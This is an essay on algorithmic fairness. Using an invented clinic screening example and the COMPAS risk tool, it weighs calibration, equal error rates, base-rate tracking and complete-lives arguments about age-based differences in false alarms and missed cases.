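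A court that convicted white defendants only if their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants if they were more likely guilty than not, would plainly be discriminating. Hellman notes that a standard of proof can also be expressed as a ratio of errors, as in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If two groups have different ratios, they seem to face different standards, which might be unfair for the same reason.

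Hellman herself explains why this appearance can mislead. A group's ratio covers everyone in it, including people with almost no evidence against them. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, courts should release far more of them than usual, even though the standard of proof had not changed. Likewise, the clinic accepts nine false alarms for each case it finds among people who score exactly 10%, whatever their age. The fiftyfold difference arises because many more old people than young people score 10% or above.

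Hellman concludes that unequal ratios don't prove unfairness, but are a reason to suspect it, to check the data, and to ask whether the groups' risks differ because of a past injustice. Suppose that prisoners who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. Its prediction may be accurate, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, also treats statistical criteria as evidence of unfairness.

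Babic and Johnson King argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in each group, rather than on the outcomes for each group. The clinic is fair by this standard if it sincerely regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm at every age.

A difference in flag rates between age groups is less suspect than one between racial groups, because growing old is not an injustice. But some old people are at high risk because an employer exposed them to asbestos decades ago. A flag that leads to a scan helps these people, whereas an insurer who used the same score to refuse them cover would add to the wrong already done to them.

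### An equal chance for everyone who is unaffected

The philosopher David Gray Grant gives a stronger defence of equal error rates. He argues that procedural fairness requires a version of equalised odds, even though the decision maker cannot tell who is unaffected. If the old woman has no tumour, that is already true when the clinic decides, and she has as good a claim to be left alone as the young man.

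Grant is particularly concerned about what he calls "evidentiary unfairness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood struggles to show that she differs from her neighbours who default. The old woman has a similar problem. She is healthy, but nothing in her records distinguishes her from the affected old people who also score 10%.

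Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, thinks the demand for equal chances comes from a different kind of case. He imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but they must leave 30 of them behind. The fair solution is a lottery that gives each of the 150 the same 20% chance of exclusion. Giving men and women unequal chances would be discrimination, and the share of eligible people excluded in each group looks just like a false-positive rate.

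The clinic cannot hold such a lottery, because it doesn't know who is healthy. It can avoid flagging the old woman only by changing the rule for everyone it cannot distinguish from her, including the 450 affected people among the 4,500 old people who score 10%. Grant could accept this and still say that she has suffered an unfairness that nobody can see. The remedy would then be a further test that separates her from the affected people, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging her would also leave those 450 people unflagged.

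### Whether she would be better off in the other group

Long also argues that a higher false-positive rate gives nobody grounds for complaint. Suppose a teacher grades two classes of 30 students. In the first class, 20 students deserve an A and ten deserve a B. In the second, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives ten Bs in the first class and 20 in the second, and a fifth of the Bs in each class are mistakes. So two of the 20 students who deserve an A in the first class get a B, a rate of 10%, compared with four of the ten in the second, a rate of 40%.

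Filbert, who is in the second class and got an undeserved B, complains that his class made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other class, because the same teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long argues that people have no complaint of unfairness based on their group membership if it gives them no reason to prefer being in the other group.

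He then makes the grading in the first class slightly harsher, so that the teacher gives 12 Bs, a quarter of them by mistake. The share of A students there who get an undeserved B rises to 15%, still below the 40% in Filbert's class. But Filbert should now prefer his own class.

The old woman's case is less simple than Filbert's, because he can take the same paper to another class, but her risk depends on her age. If she were young and still scored 10%, the clinic would still flag her, and the flag would still have a 90% chance of being wrong. But if she were young, she probably wouldn't score 10%, since 91% of unaffected young people score 2%.

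So she does have a reason to wish she were young, but that reason is the higher risk that comes with age, which the clinic did not cause. Long's argument still works as a defence of the clinic's rule, which would treat a young person with her risk in the same way. The argument does not show that the false alarms are harmless, or that the clinic has no duty to look for a better test.

Brian Hedden, another philosopher, avoids the problem of changing someone's age by imagining two rooms of people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports the marked chance as that person's risk. It seems perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and no algorithm could predict better, yet its error rates can still differ between the rooms.

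To turn the invented population into the same puzzle, suppose each person has a coin marked with a 2%, 10% or 40% chance of heads, according to their score, and heads means illness. If the old are in one room and the young in another, a rule that flags every coin marked 10% or more will wrongly flag about 56% of the coins that land tails in the old room and 9% in the young room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden considers eleven statistical measures and defends only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness.

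Grant can reply that the coin's bias, rather than how it lands, determines how its owner deserves to be treated. On that view the algorithm classifies everybody correctly, so it does not violate his version of equalised odds. This reply works well for a heart attack in the next ten years, which may depend partly on luck. It doesn't help with a tumour, which is either there or not when the clinic does the scan. Hedden's example therefore seems a better guide to prediction than to diagnosis.

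Other critics object that real social groups differ from the rooms in the coin example. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that background injustice can give us reasons to care about a model's performance that would not apply in every imaginable world. For age, the force of this objection depends on why old people are at higher risk. The coins are a good model if the risk comes from biology, but a poor one if doctors neglected old people for years and so raised the risk that the score now measures.

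Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that people with equal risk should face the same standard, provided that errors are equally harmful for each of them. If the clinic equalized false-positive rates instead, it would flag some young people who score 2%. If the young man were one of them, he could ask why the clinic was examining him instead of someone with five times his risk. The clinic could answer only that too few healthy people his age had received false alarms.

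### What a score means for one person

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

Hu gives the example of Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. The score is calibrated by both race and age, and the outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds who score 8. But it occurs in only 67.5% of women with that score, and in 70% of 20-year-old white women with that score. Choosing which of these figures to use for Emily is an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem, which calibration by race and age does not solve.

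The old woman could be in the same position as the reliable applicants whom a bank scored only by neighbourhood. Suppose half of the old people who score 10% smoke and have a 16% risk, while the other half don't smoke and have a 4% risk. The score is still calibrated by age. If she doesn't smoke, the clinic has flagged her at less than half the risk that its own threshold requires. She then has a good complaint, even though the score is calibrated for old people.

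Adding smoking to the score would help her, but Hu argues that no imperfect score can be calibrated in every group. One can always group together the people it was wrong about. For instance, the 4,950 unaffected old people whom the clinic flagged all scored at least 10%, but the actual rate in that group is zero. Checking more groups may make the clinic's predictions more accurate, but it can't guarantee that a score of 10% means the same for everyone.

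Hu's argument does not favour equal error rates, because every criterion based on groups has the same weakness. The 56% false-positive rate is an average across unaffected old people, and this woman's own chance of a false alarm may be different. Unaffected old people who smoke, for example, might have a much higher rate than those who don't. Hu also leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason. One such reason applies here, because a score that overstated old people's risk would lead the clinic to apply a stricter standard to them without realising it.

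Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker criterion than calibration, called base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base risks. The clinic's score meets it because the average scores of the old and the young, 11.3% and 3.1%, equal their base risks. Eva's criterion therefore does not support the old woman's complaint. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that even this weaker criterion is incompatible with equalised odds except in trivial cases.

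Eva illustrates his view with a score for drivers that uses only their credit rating. It gives drivers with good credit a 5% risk and those with bad credit a 10% risk.

| Driver | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk. Compared with young drivers, the score is too harsh on old drivers with good credit and too lenient on those with bad credit. Eva thinks these errors cancel, making the score fair to both age groups. Hu replies that this is little comfort to the old driver with good credit. The score also divides young drivers by credit, which is unrelated to their risk.

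Hu's objection is convincing, and the invented population gives a more extreme case. If the clinic randomly shuffled the scores among all old people, their average would stay at 11.3%, so the score would still pass Eva's test. But an old person with a 2% risk could receive a score of 40%. Base-rate tracking can detect a score that exaggerates the difference between age groups, but it does very little to protect any individual.

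Eva's intuition is that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. But airports search everybody's bags, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and many people consider this fair because it ignores differences in risk. The clinic could likewise biopsy everyone. Both age groups would then have a false-positive rate of 100%, which is tolerable for a bag search but not for a biopsy.

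Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues instead that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups. The clinic's flag fails this test if the test is taken literally, since 17.5% of flagged old people are affected but only 13% of flagged young people are. The flag is thus slightly less reliable for the young, the opposite of what the old woman alleges. The difference disappears if we compare people with the same score. This seems the better test, because a group's PPV also depends on how far its flagged members' scores are above the threshold.

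Hinsch adds two demands of distributive justice, that the burden on each individual be proportionate and that the procedure fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens in society. Both concern how being flagged affects people, which no error rate measures. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* likewise raises the possibility that neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

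### Growing into the higher-risk group

Age differs from race because people who live long enough pass through every age group, whereas few people ever change race. A rule that treats the young and the old differently can therefore treat everyone the same way over a complete life.

Norman Daniels builds on this fact in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), a book about sharing health care between young and old. He asks how prudent people would spread a fair share of care over their lives if they did not know how old they were. They would not insist on the same care at every age, because their needs would change.

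Suppose 10,000 people live through all three ages in the invented population, and the clinic screens each of them once at each age. Under the common threshold they have 8,370 false alarms, or 0.84 per person, mostly in old age. Equalizing the false-positive rates across ages would raise this to about 12,600, or 1.26 per person, and find about the same number of cases. If errors do equal harm at every age, prudent people would choose the common threshold.

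This gives the clinic a good answer to the old woman. When she was the young man's age, her chance of a false alarm was as low as his is now, and his will rise to her current level if he reaches her age. Equalising their false-alarm rates would give him more false alarms now and fewer later, but more in total.

The answer assumes that the rule stays the same for decades. A 70-year-old whose bank adopts a fraud model today may never have benefited from it as a young customer, and the bank will probably replace it long before today's young customers turn 70. The clinic's case is stronger if people had no screening when they were young, because then they had no false alarms, though they also missed any benefit from screening.

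People who die young pose a more serious problem. Someone who dies at 30 never faces the false alarms of old age, so the extra burden on the old does them no wrong. But the clinic misses 58% of affected young people. If the disease is fatal, some of them will die before they reach the age at which the clinic catches 93% of cases, so better detection in old age cannot compensate them.

The argument is weaker still if risk falls with age, because the burden then comes early in life. The false-positive rate of COMPAS, for example, is about three times as high for defendants under 25 as for those over 45. A defendant who dies at 30 has had the higher rate and never gets the lower one. Most people also never go before a judge in their twenties, and someone first arrested at 50 gets the lower rate without ever having had the higher one.

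People who face equal chances over a lifetime still don't have equal lives. An unnecessary blood test at 70 is easy to weigh against the tests a person avoided at 30. But having avoided tests earlier doesn't repair a permanent injury from a needless biopsy. Similarly, if someone loses a job or a university place because they were detained at 20, a lower chance of detention at 50 won't restore it. The complete-lives argument can justify the chances people face, but it is little help to someone who suffers a serious harm that happens only once.

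In *Justice Across Ages* (2021), Juliana Bidadanure accepts that complete lives matter but argues that people of different ages must also be able to live as equals at any given time. In a society where masters and servants regularly swapped places, everyone might have an equally good life overall, but at any moment half the population would be subordinate to the other half.

An extra medical appointment does not put the old woman in that position. She would be closer to it if every bank used the same fraud model and refused her an account, since she would then be shut out of much of ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Creel and Hellman, who think an arbitrary rule becomes a moral concern when it leads to widespread exclusion from important opportunities. The fact that everyone will one day be old does not make such exclusion acceptable.

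### Help, exclusion and punishment

The same gap in false-positive rates can seem unfair to either group, depending on whether being flagged harms or benefits people. Long imagines a programme that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would still have the higher false-positive rate, but a false positive would now be someone who received money and was not rearrested. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would deny some of them money that white defendants with the same risk would receive.

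| What the flag brings | Unaffected person who is flagged | Affected person who is missed | Age group with more reason to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tests | Has needless tests | Goes without treatment | The old about needless tests, the young about missed cases |
| Refusal of a bank account | Cannot open an account despite being honest | Opens an account and commits fraud | Honest applicants over 50 |
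| Detention before trial | Loses their freedom needlessly | Goes free and may harm someone | Defendants under 25 |
| Support to avoid reoffending | Gets help they did not need | Goes without help | Defendants over 45 |

When a flag brings help, the important rate is the true-positive rate (TPR). COMPAS has a much higher TPR for defendants under 25 than for those over 45, so older defendants would have more reason to object to the score if a flag meant a place on a good support programme, while young defendants would have more reason to object if it meant detention.

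The healthy old woman's counterpart is an affected young man who scores 2%. The clinic finds 93% of affected old people but only 42% of affected young people, and he is one of the 180 young people it misses. His complaint is at least as serious as hers, since he goes without treatment while she has a test she didn't need. Anyone who regards unequal false-positive rates as unfair to the old should also regard unequal true-positive rates as unfair to the young. Raising the threshold for the old and lowering it for the young would reduce both gaps, but it would also cause more false alarms, as already described.

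The clinic can also give the young man the same defence it gives the old woman, that it treats people with equal risk equally. It would not have flagged an old person with a 2% risk either, and it misses 80 affected old people with that score. Long says his arguments about false positives apply equally to missed cases. If this is a good answer to her, it is also a good answer to him.

He can still ask for a better score, since this one ranks young people poorly. Long thinks people may have a complaint if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available tool, and argues that such a complaint is not about unfairness between groups. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

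A medical flag also differs from detention in who gains from it. Before the clinic examines her, the old woman has a one-in-ten chance of being affected. She might reasonably accept a probable false alarm in case she is, much as people buy insurance. A defendant gains nothing from detention, even if the prediction is right, because the benefit goes to possible victims. Aziz Huq argues that these benefits should count when the victims belong to the same racial group as the defendants. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the people whom the algorithm scores. This dispute matters less in medical screening, because the people who benefit most are among those scored.

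An old person who is offered a test can also usually decline it, whereas a defendant cannot decline detention. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever possible. This would make each false positive much less harmful, though it would not close the gap in false-positive rates.

When a flag punishes or excludes people, a high false-positive rate can make each false positive more harmful. Long points out that when a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more harm than the last. He accepts that this would justify a higher threshold for that community. A bank could apply the same reasoning to honest older applicants if each refusal made it harder for them to open an account elsewhere.
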